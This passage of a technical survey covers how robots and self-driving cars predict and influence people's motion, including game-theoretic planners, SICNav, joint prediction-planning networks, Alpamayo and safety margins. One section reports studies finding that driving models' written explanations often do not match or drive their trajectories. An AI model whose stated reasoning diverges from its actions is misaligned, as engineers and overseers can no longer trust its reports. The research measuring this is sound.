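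The main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver may yield, but only if the self-driving car edges into the intersection to show that it is trying to turn. A passive planner doesn't account for this effect, so it keeps the car outside the intersection until the road is clear. An active planner edges the car in, then completes the turn if the driver slows and otherwise waits.

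To find such plans, Rhinehart and colleagues chose the robot's random numbers in a step-by-step model like *PRECOG*'s. Each number determines how the robot responds to the positions so far, so the same set of numbers can make the robot turn after one reaction and wait after a different one. This time the planner also drove a simulated car in CARLA.

The test had three manoeuvres: the left turn, overtaking on a motorway, and a right turn into an occupied lane. In each one, the other driver might or might not cooperate. Adding up the 90 runs per planner gives these totals:

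| Planner | Reached the goal | As fast as an expert, with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, no influence on the driver | 90 | 0 |
| Plans the driver's path as well as its own | 82 | 30 |
| Actively contingent | 83 | 82 |

The planner with a fixed path always reached its goal but never quickly, because it waited for the other car every time. Rhinehart and colleagues call it underconfident. The planner in the middle row chose the best joint future and acted as if the other driver had agreed to it. They call this planner overconfident because it led to near-collisions whenever the other driver did not yield.

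Trautman's cafeteria robot also followed its part of the most probable joint outcome, so it could in principle make the same mistake. A slow robot can usually stop when a person fails to cooperate, but a car halfway across a lane may have no safe option left.

The contingent planner succeeded among drivers that followed hand-written decision trees, and the same trees generated its training data. It could therefore accurately predict how often edging forward would work. On a real road, it would have to learn this from recordings, with the hidden causes and false correlations described in the previous section. If it overestimates its influence on other drivers, it will edge out in front of some who do not intend to stop.

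A planner that ignores its influence on others can be too bold as well as too cautious. Its fixed forecast may show a gap staying open for three seconds, so it drives towards the gap, when the driver behind the gap would speed up to close it. An active planner can also be too cautious, for example if it learned from aggressive drivers and predicts that every driver will close the gap.

### The other driver as a player in a game

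Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, took influence further. They modelled the human driver as an optimal planner with a reward function of their own, and let the car plan with the driver's best response in mind. In the notation of Sadigh and colleagues, with $x_0$ as the current state and $u_R$ and $u_H$ as the plans of the robot car and the human, the human's response is

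$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H),$$

and the car chooses

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\left(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\right).$$

The human's reward $R_H$ comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward that best explains recorded behaviour. The method assumes people choose an action with probability proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, so they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

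*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this arrangement as a two-player leader–follower game. Economists call it a *Stackelberg game*. Invented rewards for the merge show how it works, with the ego car's reward first in each pair:

| | Driver yields | Driver goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car pulls ahead | 0, −1 | −20, −10 |
| Ego car holds back | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |

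If the ego car pulls ahead, the driver yields, because yielding (−1) is better for the driver than risking a crash (−10), and the ego car gets 0. If the ego car holds back, the driver goes first and the ego car gets −2. The ego car therefore pulls ahead.

The optimisation produced behaviour that looks like communication, although no one programmed any signals into the system. The car merged in front of a human to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. A user study suggested that real people respond as intended. The work influenced later designs, including GameFormer, which builds repeated rounds of mutual response into a neural network.

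One objection is that drivers are not optimal planners. Under the $\exp(R_H)$ rule, a driver in the table who sees the danger clearly goes first about once in 8,000 times. But a driver who expects the ego car to back off may value going first at −3 instead of −10, and the same rule then gives a 12 percent chance of going first. This lowers the ego car's expected reward for pulling ahead to −2.4, so holding back becomes the better choice. A planner that considers only the driver's best response misses this risk, because yielding still has the higher reward for the driver.

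In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues have the car estimate each driver's reward function on the road, including driving style and attention level. The car can also act to learn more about a driver. Its own reward then includes the expected drop in entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the driver. If the car considers a driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the entropy is 0.69. If inching forward would make it 90 percent sure, the entropy would fall to 0.33, and the car may choose to do so. In their tests, such probing clearly outperformed passive observation. The method still depends on a reward function that can describe the driver, and a driver who hasn't seen the car may not respond to probing.

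A second strong assumption in the formula for $u_H^*$ is that the human responds to the whole of $u_R$, including the part the car has not yet carried out. Tang and colleagues' objection to conditional forecasts therefore applies here too, although replanning at short intervals limits the resulting error.

Games can also have several equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player would gain by changing their choice alone. The table has two, one where the ego car goes and the driver yields, and one where the reverse happens. The Stackelberg formulation avoids this ambiguity by making the ego car the leader. But if the human driver also expects to lead, both cars will go, which is the crash outcome in the table.

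The remaining objection is the amount of computation required. The planner must work out the human's best response to every candidate plan, and with more people, each person's best response depends on everyone else's. Li and colleagues note that game-theoretic methods are hard to extend to many agents. They instead treat other drivers as part of the environment and train the planner to infer whether each driver is conservative or aggressive and whether that driver intends to yield.

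Rhinehart and colleagues also point out that the 2016 planner accounts for its influence on other drivers but produces one fixed sequence of actions. Unlike a contingency plan, that sequence has no second branch for a driver who responds differently.

### SICNav: pedestrians' decisions inside the robot's

Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SICNav*, apply the leader–follower idea to crowds, with a much simpler model of each person. They assume that pedestrians follow ORCA, the avoidance rule behind the crowd simulator that Rahimi and colleagues used. At each step, a pedestrian picks the velocity closest to the one they would prefer, subject to not colliding with anyone soon:

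$$\min_{v} \; \lVert v - v_{\text{pref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert \le v_{\max}, \quad n_l^\top v \ge \rho_l \;\text{ for each other agent } l.$$

The direction $n_l$ and threshold $\rho_l$ depend on where agent $l$ is and how it is moving. Together they rule out velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time, such as two seconds. For example, if a person wants to walk straight ahead at 1.3 metres per second, and the constraint from an approaching robot requires them to move right at 0.2 metres per second or more, the closest permitted velocity is 1.3 ahead and 0.2 to the right. If the robot steers away and the threshold falls to 0.05, the predicted rightward velocity also falls to 0.05. In a dense crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies every constraint, so SICNav relaxes the constraints between agents by the smallest amount that makes some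 velocity permissible.

The robot's planning problem has the usual objective, dynamics and minimum distances, plus a constraint that each person's velocity at each step solves that person's ORCA problem. This makes it a *bilevel* optimisation, with small problems inside a larger one. With three people and a two-second horizon divided into quarter-second steps, there are 24 inner problems.

Solving all of these again for every candidate plan would be slow. SICNav instead replaces each inner problem with its *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that hold exactly at the optimum. Each constraint gets a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that measures how hard it pushes. For the pedestrian above, with only the robot's constraint active, the conditions include

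$$2(v - v_{\text{pref}}) = \lambda n, \qquad \lambda\,(n^\top v - \rho) = 0.$$

With $n$ pointing right and $\rho = 0.2$, the conditions give $\lambda = 0.4$. If the preferred velocity already satisfied the constraint, $\lambda$ would be zero. The ORCA problem is convex and always has exactly one solution, so these conditions can replace it without changing the best overall plan. The robot then solves one large problem whose unknowns are its own path, everyone's velocities and all the multipliers.

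The large optimization problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a plan that is only locally good. It may also fail to converge when two constraints on a person line up. SICNav therefore starts from a safe trajectory, built by having the robot follow ORCA too, and uses that trajectory if the solver finds nothing better.

At each step, these pedestrians react only to current positions and velocities, whereas the driver in the 2016 game knows the robot's plan. The pedestrians' predicted motion therefore never depends on what the robot does later.

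### How SICNav performed

Samavi and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios in which a robot had to get through a doorway one metre wide, with three or five people who also had to pass through it. The main comparison was with an otherwise identical planner that assumed everyone would keep their current velocity. Collisions are the share of time steps in which the robot overlapped someone:

| Simulated people | Time, SICNav (s) | Time, fixed forecast (s) | Collisions, SICNav | Collisions, fixed forecast |
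|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, following ORCA | 4.37 | 7.06 | 0% | 1% |
| 5, following ORCA | 6.27 | 7.47 | 1% | 5% |
| 3, following social forces | 4.81 | 6.25 | 1% | 2% |
| 5, following social forces | 5.14 | 7.30 | 2% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the simulated people behave exactly as SICNav assumes. SICNav keeps its advantage in the social force rows, which are a fairer test. In one scene, the planner with fixed forecasts moved back and forth in front of a person blocking the doorway, while SICNav predicted that the person would step aside, approached, and got through. Neither simulation included people who refuse to move.

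ORCA is only moderately accurate at forecasting. Its most likely prediction had an average error of 0.56 metres over the five ETH and UCY scenes, compared with 0.38 metres for *Trajectron++*. ORCA is useful mainly because it can be built into a planner.

The researchers then ran 80 trials with a 20-kilogram robot and up to three people, who crossed a five-by-nine-metre room. With three people, the SICNav robot strayed an average of 0.17 metres from the direct path and spent 0.36 seconds too close to someone, compared with 0.27 metres and 0.77 seconds for the fixed-forecast robot. With one or two people, the SICNav robot spent slightly more time too close than the fixed-forecast robot did.

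In a separate demonstration, two people walked straight at the robot without trying to avoid it. SICNav kept predicting that they would go around, but it replanned ten times a second, so the robot backed away each time they came closer and continued to its goal once they stopped. A wrong forecast does little harm as long as the robot can avoid a collision until the next plan is ready. This condition is reasonable for a small robot at walking speed but much harder to meet for a car at 50 km/h, which cannot stop or reverse between plans.

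### Adding diffusion forecasts

The first SICNav robot estimated each person's goal by extending their current velocity, which fails when someone is about to turn. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) replaces this estimate with a diffusion model that jointly forecasts the motion of everyone nearby. The model normally takes 100 denoising steps, but the robot uses a two-step version that runs in under a tenth of a second.

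The planner gives every joint forecast a weight. A person's intended next position is the weighted average of their positions in the forecasts, and ORCA then finds the collision-free movement closest to the intended one. For the next step, the planner raises the weights of forecasts that agree with the corrected position and lowers the rest.

Suppose two forecasts are equally likely, and one puts a person 0.3 metres to the left while the other puts them 0.3 metres to the right. Their average puts the person straight ahead, which is the averaging problem again. If the robot plans to go right, ORCA might move the person's predicted position 0.1 metres to the left. With an illustrative setting of the weighting formula, this shift raises the left-hand forecast's weight from 0.50 to 0.92, and from the next step the planner predicts that the person will pass on the left.

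This procedure selects futures that fit the robot's plan, and the optimiser can choose a plan in which people are predicted to move aside. The planner has no second branch in case they don't. It guarantees only that the robot's path avoids the corrected forecasts, so the robot could still collide with someone who moves differently.

Samavi and colleagues compared several planners in 500 simulated corridor scenarios, each with three people whose ORCA settings were random and hidden from the robot:

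| Planner | Success | Time (s) | Collisions per second | Stops per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICNav, joint diffusion forecasts | 100% | 6.82 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| SICNav, separate diffusion forecasts | 98% | 7.54 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| SICNav, extended velocity | 95% | 8.86 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Fixed constant-velocity forecast | 97% | 6.53 | 0.018 | 0.55 |

Joint forecasts led to about half as many stops as separate ones. The planner that ignored people's reactions was the fastest, but it collided three times as often as the best version of SICNav. It also stopped more than twice as often, so it was too aggressive in some situations and too cautious in others.

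In 240 laboratory runs with people, the version with joint forecasts took the shortest and quickest routes when two or three people were present. The version that assumed people would keep their current velocity spent the least time within 0.45 metres of anyone, but people had gone further out of their way to avoid it. In one run, a person veered off and the robot predicted that they would keep going in that direction. It then turned towards them and forced them further off course. All the robots used a version of SICNav, so the runs compare forecasting methods and don't show whether bilevel planning itself helps.

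Outdoors, with only a lidar and wheel sensors, the robot covered 8.86 kilometres of pavements and campus paths in 2 hours and 26 minutes, and met up to eight pedestrians at a time. It drove itself 99.03 percent of the time, and a person controlled it for the remaining minute and a half or so. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 7 kilometres in two hours, indoors and outdoors. These runs show that the method works with ordinary sensors, but no other planner drove the same routes for comparison.

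### When people do not make room

All the crowd planners above assume that people will do some of the avoiding. Stratton and colleagues tested that assumption with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of people carried blocks between six small tables to build towers, while a robot crossed the same cramped space. The robot used five models of human motion in turn, with the same controller. One of them, CoHAN, plans the person's and the robot's paths together, assuming that both will cooperate.

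The cooperative models did no better than simpler ones. When the robot gave way, people often did not give way in return, and the robot performed worse. A robot that plans on people sharing the work of giving way can therefore end up doing most of it.

This appears to conflict with Trautman's conclusion that a model of cooperation is critical in dense crowds. The setting may explain the difference. People crossing a cafeteria can make room by shifting half a step, but in a narrow workspace one side often has to stop, and the participants had a reason to keep walking because they had towers to finish.

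## Driving models that predict and plan in one network

When prediction and planning are separate components, the planner receives information about other people in a fixed format, usually a list of weighted trajectories, which may leave out a road worker's hand signal. The prediction network's training goal can also differ from what the planner needs. If the network is trained to lower minADE, improving its forecast for a car that is driving away counts as much as improving its forecast for a driver at a merge, although only the second helps the planner.

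*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of jointly trained driving networks to problems like these. It describes UniAD, a 2023 network, as a turning point because its designers trained detection, tracking, mapping and prediction to serve the final plan. Training such a network uses errors in the plan to adjust the weights that produce the forecasts, so the forecasts can become more accurate where the plan depends on them. Prediction and planning can also share one encoder, which saves computing time.

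### One known goal and many unknown ones

On the road, the network is given the ego car's destination but not other drivers' destinations, so, as Selzer and Flohr point out in *PlanTRansformer* (2026), its plan can be a single trajectory while its forecasts for others need several modes. This difference makes joint training awkward. Recordings contain no labels for what drivers intended, but a designer can see from a recorded track that a driver turned left and give the network that fact during training. The network then learns to rely on information about other drivers that it will never have on the road. If the designer instead withholds every agent's destination, including the ego car's, the network has to plan without the information it needs to choose between turning left and going straight.

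GameFormer, published in 2023, focused instead on how each agent's motion depends on the others'. It takes tracked objects and a map as input. A first decoder forecasts the motion of every agent, including the ego car, from the scene alone. Each later decoder takes the previous round's trajectories and revises every agent's motion in response to the others'. The idea comes from level-k game theory, in which a level-1 player responds to players who ignore everyone, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Unlike the leader–follower planners described earlier, GameFormer treats no agent as the leader.

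In the merge, the first round might send both cars forward. In the second, each responds to the other's approach, so the forecast for the human driver shifts towards braking and the ego car's plan towards waiting. If both now wait, a third round could send both forward again. Training on recorded outcomes discourages this oscillation, but a fixed number of rounds doesn't guarantee that the trajectories will stop changing.

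### Hiding the other agents' commands

PlanTRansformer addresses the difference in goals by giving each agent one of six commands: left turn, straight on, right turn, stationary, unknown, or a category for pedestrians and cyclists. Simple rules derive the commands from the recorded motion. Each command sets the starting point from which the decoder builds trajectories, so "left turn" steers it towards where left-turning vehicles usually end up.

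At first, the network receives the true command for 90 percent of the surrounding agents. Over the last five passes through the data, training gradually replaces these commands with "unknown", the value the network will receive for other agents on the road. The ego car keeps its command. The network can therefore learn what a left turn looks like from every vehicle in the data, then learn to work without the other agents' commands.

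As a predictor, PlanTRansformer raised the mean average precision of MTR, the forecasting network it extends, from 0.401 to 0.419 for single agents and from 0.210 to 0.217 for pairs. For pairs, minFDE got slightly worse. As a planner, it competed with GameFormer in an open-loop test on Waymo data. Selzer and Flohr could not reproduce the published results of earlier models, so they also retrained GameFormer themselves:

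| Model | Planning error at 5 s (m) | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer, as published | 2.45 | 7.5% | 1.98% |
| GameFormer, retrained | 2.70 | 12.2% | 2.71% |
| PlanTRansformer | 2.34 | 8.5% | 2.16% |

The PlanTRansformer paper reports a 15.5 percent reduction in planning error compared with a retrained GameFormer, but it calculates this by dividing the improvement by PlanTRansformer's own error. Dividing by GameFormer's error gives a reduction of 13.4 percent. Compared with the published GameFormer, the reduction is 4.5 percent, and PlanTRansformer collides more often. Some of the advantage may come from giving the network commands that indicate which way the ego car will turn. In a smaller experiment, adding these commands produced most of the gain in precision, but no experiment compared hiding them gradually with hiding them from the start.

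PlanTRansformer's training also penalises trajectories that bring agents too close together. That makes sense for a plan, but it also biases forecasts against conflicts, as the overlap penalties described earlier do. In some of Selzer and Flohr's examples, the penalty made the forecasts for other vehicles more cautious than their real motion. A planner that relies on such forecasts may plan as if other drivers will make room when they won't.

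### Two tasks competing for the same weights

Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, looked for a conflict between prediction and planning inside the network. They used small networks for robots in crowds, where the two tasks share an encoder with little spare capacity. They trained a separate copy of one pretrained network for each task, recorded how far every weight moved, and counted how many of the most-changed weights were the same in both copies.

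When Seo and colleagues took the top 10 percent of weights for each task, the overlap was 8 percent of all the weights selected. With the top 50 percent, it was 39 percent. Most of this increase comes from selecting more weights, since two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 5 and 33 percent. Seo and colleagues instead interpret it as growing competition for the same weights. Their performance results are better evidence of conflict. When they combined the two copies, using more of one task's changes soon stopped helping, but it kept helping when they applied only that task's changes.

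Their remedy assigns each weight to at most one task during this training. The two tasks take turns claiming the unassigned weights that matter most to them, and each then updates only its own. The final network combines the largest 1 percent of the changes from each copy. An optional last stage trains the remaining weights on both tasks together. On JRDB, a dataset of people recorded around a mobile robot, the average errors were:

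| Training | Planning error (m) | Prediction error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 0.40 | 1.98 |
| Prediction only | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Separate weights, then combined | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The same, followed by joint training | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The model in the last row nearly matches the specialist at prediction and beats the specialist at planning, so joint training still helped once each task had some weights of its own. Two earlier joint planners, DIPP and DTPP, had larger errors on both tasks, but their architectures differ, so weight conflicts may not be the reason. All these errors are distances from recorded paths, and a robot can behave well on a different path.

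### Waymo's shared decoder and separate check

The networks above take a list of tracked objects as input. Others take raw sensor data, and their designers must decide how much of the usual structure to keep.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, describes a system with two encoders in its December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini to interpret rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the first encoder may detect nothing in the way, while the second can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

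Both encoders feed a single decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates the car's own trajectory. The components exchange learned vectors, so training can adjust the whole system at once. The system also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses for safety checks on the road and for simulation. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

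A separate onboard validation layer then checks the generated trajectory. The post doesn't describe what the layer checks or how often it rejects a plan. The layer's independence matters because the decoder that generates the trajectory also supplies signals for validating it. If the decoder misses a pedestrian, the plan may cross that person's path and the signals may not reveal the error. The layer would then need another source of information to catch it.

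### ProDrive: imagining the scene after each plan

*ProDrive* (Fu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) predicts the whole scene instead of a list of trajectories. The planner uses camera images to propose 64 candidate four-second trajectories. For each candidate, a second network, the world model, predicts how an overhead map of the surroundings will change. The system then scores each candidate for its similarity to human driving and for expected collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the highest score.

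The planner and the world model train together. The world model takes the planner's internal vectors and the proposed path as input, and errors in its scores adjust both networks.

Fu and colleagues tested ProDrive on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned trajectories against recorded traffic that doesn't react. The overall score multiplies marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. ProDrive scored 86.6, human drivers 94.8, and the closest competitor, Hydra-MDP, 86.5. Fu and colleagues write that ProDrive leads on every measure, but their results put Hydra-MDP ahead on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. ProDrive has a narrow overall lead because it makes more progress.

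The component tests support the design more strongly. The score fell to 83.5 when a simple network rated the candidates without predicting the future scene, and to 85.8 when the world model could not adjust the planner during training.

However, ProDrive probably doesn't learn how others react to the ego car. To create a training target for a candidate plan, Fu and colleagues take the recorded future map and redraw only the ego car at its new position. As in replayed traffic, the other road users follow their recorded paths even if the plan would have made them react. Testing on NAVSIM can't reveal this flaw, because its traffic follows the recording too.

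### Alpamayo: a written reason before the trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces text and motion. From the camera images and the car's recent motion, it writes a short causal explanation, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. A second network, the action expert, then generates the car's trajectory from the internal features of the images, the past motion and the explanation. The model does not output explicit forecasts of other road users.

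The action expert starts from random values and refines them in ten steps,

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1\; v(a, o, r),$$

where $a$ is a sequence of 64 accelerations and path curvatures covering 6.4 seconds, $o$ the camera images and past motion, and $r$ the written reasoning. The network $v$ estimates the direction in which to move $a$. Because $r$ is one of its inputs, the explanation can influence the motion, but nothing in the formula forces it to.

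Much of the work went into the explanations used for training. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be careful, or explained a manoeuvre by something that had not yet happened, because the labellers had watched the whole clip. The second fault resembles the leak Tang and colleagues found in conditional forecasts. For *Alpamayo-R1*, labellers identify relevant causes using only the two seconds before a decision. They then pick the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and write a sentence linking it to those causes. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and a language model labelled the rest.

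After this training, reinforcement learning rewards good explanations, good trajectories and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reports that *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, and NVIDIA has tested the model in a car on city streets.

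These gains show that training with explanations helped, but the sentence the model writes in a scene may not determine what the car does there.

### Changing the reason and watching the trajectory

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in October 2026. They kept the scene and random seed fixed, edited the reasoning a model had written, and let the model generate a new trajectory. Even a harmless change of wording can shift the output slightly. They therefore measured how far each edit moved the trajectory from the original, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

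$$\Delta_T = \mathcal{D}(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - \mathcal{D}(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the average distance between two trajectories, $a_T$ the trajectory after edit $T$, and $a_{\text{self}}$ the trajectory from the unedited reasoning. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for three models on 349 real driving events:

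| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | *Alpamayo-R1* | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Rewrite the decision to be wrong | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Negate the decision | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 |

Deleting the reasoning text of Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to *Alpamayo-R1*, changed its trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing the text did. Changing the text's meaning had a larger effect, 14 to 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. This may be because the model can work out nearly the same plan from the images alone, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. AutoVLA, by contrast, reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. ORION, a fourth model tested on other scenes, also reacted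 more to missing or meaningless text than to most changes of meaning.

An average shift of 0.64 metres is small for an edit that reverses a major decision. In the merge, the car's position after four seconds differs by 24 metres depending on whether it yields or goes first. But many of the edits changed smaller decisions, such as moving over slightly within a lane, and the average shift had grown to 2.1 metres by the end of the trajectory. The wording therefore has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5, though much less than a reader would expect from the sentence.

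Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited explanations with the motion that followed. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The count was 59 of 121 for *Alpamayo-R1* and 187 of 202 for AutoVLA, which was tested on a different set of scenes. The Alpamayo results are close to chance, but the test may understate how well the explanations matched the motion. It used only the sideways position of the end point, and a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still finish to the right. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that its explanations mostly described turns.

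In a further test, the researchers took the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images. The new explanations didn't mention the object, but in some scenes the trajectory didn't follow the manoeuvre they described. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

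### Testing whether models know what matters

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether driving models can identify the causes of their own car's behaviour. It sorts the visible objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups. An *active* object, such as a green light, affects the car now. A *dormant* object, such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crosswalk, could soon affect it. A *distractor*, such as a parked car off to the side, has no plausible effect. A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46 percent of the scenes.

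The benchmark has 7,285 questions derived from these labels, most with yes-or-no answers. One question might be whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference trajectories that show how the car might move after such a change. Recordings don't contain this counterfactual motion, so software constructed the trajectories and checked them for collisions.

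In four pairs matched by Chembu and colleagues, the driving model scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than its general counterpart. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent of the questions correctly, below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing. Its general counterpart, Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6 percent, the best of the 13 models. Answers that the software could not read counted as wrong, so some of the drop may have occurred because the driving model no longer reliably answered in the requested form.

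Across the 13 models, question accuracy was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error on the original scenes, 0.68 metres, but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. When the prompt described a changed scene, its error against the reference rose to 2.90 metres for questions about what would happen next.

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in one scene with explanations that called for conflicting behaviour, and Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory didn't change. That fits the deletion result above, but the larger study found that changing the meaning of the reasoning moves the trajectory on average, so this scene is not typical of the model.

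Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, offer a possible explanation for the weak link between explanation and motion. They ranked the parts of Alpamayo-1.5's language network by their estimated contribution to writing the explanation and, separately, to producing the motion. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of 36 layers, then diverged. In the last layers, the parts that matter for writing work mainly on text, while those that matter for motion also use the images and the car's past movement. Removing parts based on only one ranking damaged performance on the other task.

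Neither test of stated reasoning covered Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer model with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA presents the model's explanations as a way to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in closed-loop simulation, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor, so the ranges overlap. These scores measure driving, and a model can drive better without its explanations becoming more accurate.

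### What engineers can still inspect

Suppose the ego car pulls out at the merge, the human driver doesn't yield, and the two cars nearly collide. If the system makes explicit forecasts, engineers can check the log for the predicted probability that the driver would yield. If it was 0.95, the forecast was probably wrong, but if it was 0.5, the plan was too risky. Over thousands of merges, they can also check whether drivers yielded about 95 percent of the time when the forecast was 0.95.

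Alpamayo's log would contain a trajectory and a sentence, such as "the other driver is making room." The sentence has no probability that engineers could check, and the model might have produced the same motion without it. The network may well contain something like a forecast, but nobody can score it directly or use it to predict what the driver would do if the ego car waited. ProDrive's predicted maps fall somewhere in between, since they show where vehicles might be but don't list each driver's possible choices with probabilities.

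In return, a network without this interface can use details that a list of trajectories would leave out, and its designers can train it on driving without labelling everyone's motion. However, the experiments above don't show that dropping explicit forecasts improves driving. NVIDIA compared versions with and without written reasoning, not with and without forecasts. Fu and colleagues found that removing the predicted scene made plans worse, and the best network in Seo and colleagues' study still forecast every neighbour's motion.

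Waymo keeps the forecasts as an output, which preserves much of engineers' ability to check them. But a shared network can output a forecast that didn't affect its plan, just as it can output a sentence that didn't. In the older pipeline, the forecast is the planner's only information about what people will do, so any change to the forecast enters the planner's calculation. For a shared decoder, engineers would need a test like the one Manalu and colleagues ran on text. They would change the forecast so that the driver goes first, then see whether the car still pulls out. Waymo's post doesn't report such a test.

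## Keeping a safety margin when predictions are wrong

A planner can use its forecasts as intended and still cause a crash, because some forecasts are wrong. In the merge, a driver with a correctly estimated 95 percent chance of yielding still goes first one time in twenty. A safety margin is extra space or time that keeps such an error from ending in a collision. How large it must be depends on the kind of error.

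Some errors come from unusual behaviour, such as a pedestrian turning back halfway across the road for a dropped phone. Others come from unfamiliar places, such as when a network trained only on Boston traffic, where cars keep right, is used in Singapore, where they keep left. The predictor also makes no forecast for a person hidden behind a parked van, because that person has no track.

Tracking mistakes also affect predictions for people in plain view. Suppose a simple predictor calculates a car's speed from its last two positions, measured a tenth of a second apart. If the latest position is off by 10 centimetres, the speed is off by 1 metre per second, and the forecast four seconds ahead is off by about 4 metres.

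### Everything another driver could do

The most cautious approach ignores what people will probably do and considers everything they could do. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a safety layer based on *reachable sets*. The reachable set of a road user at time $t$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, x(t) \;:\; x(0) \in \mathcal{X}^0,\; u(s) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for } 0 \le s \le t \,\}.$$

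The set $\mathcal{X}^0$ contains every current state that fits the measurements, so it covers tracking errors up to a stated size. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every acceleration the road user is assumed capable of. If the ego car's planned positions never overlap anyone's reachable positions at the same moment, no behaviour within those limits can cause a collision.

The sets grow quickly. Pek and colleagues allow vehicles to accelerate or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. With that limit and an assumed top speed of 16 metres per second, the human driver in the merge, who is travelling at 8, could be anywhere in these ranges:

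| Seconds ahead | Nearest position (m) | Furthest position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 |
| 3 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 |

The merge point is 32 metres ahead of the driver, so it is inside the set from 2.25 seconds onwards. The ego car would arrive after four seconds, so the merge fails a check of the car's whole plan. Pek and colleagues warn that such sets can block the entire drivable area over long horizons. A car is then stuck, like the freezing robot described earlier.

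They limit this growth in two ways. The layer at first assumes that everyone obeys certain traffic rules, such as not reversing in a lane, and drops a rule for any road user who breaks it. It also checks only a short piece of the intended plan, followed by a *fail-safe trajectory* that brings the car to a safe state. In the merge, the ego car could follow its plan for half a second and then brake at 4 metres per second squared, stopping 20 metres before the merge point. This passes the check, so the car can continue for now. The layer repeats the check with new measurements, which often show that the intended plan has become safe. If they don't, the car carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

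In two tests, the layer found a safe way out in 16 milliseconds when a car cut in on a motorway and in 14 milliseconds when a pedestrian crossed against a red light. But the pedestrian test assumed a maximum acceleration of only 0.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, a person standing at the kerb can move at most 1.2 metres in two seconds, so someone who breaks into a run would soon be outside the set.

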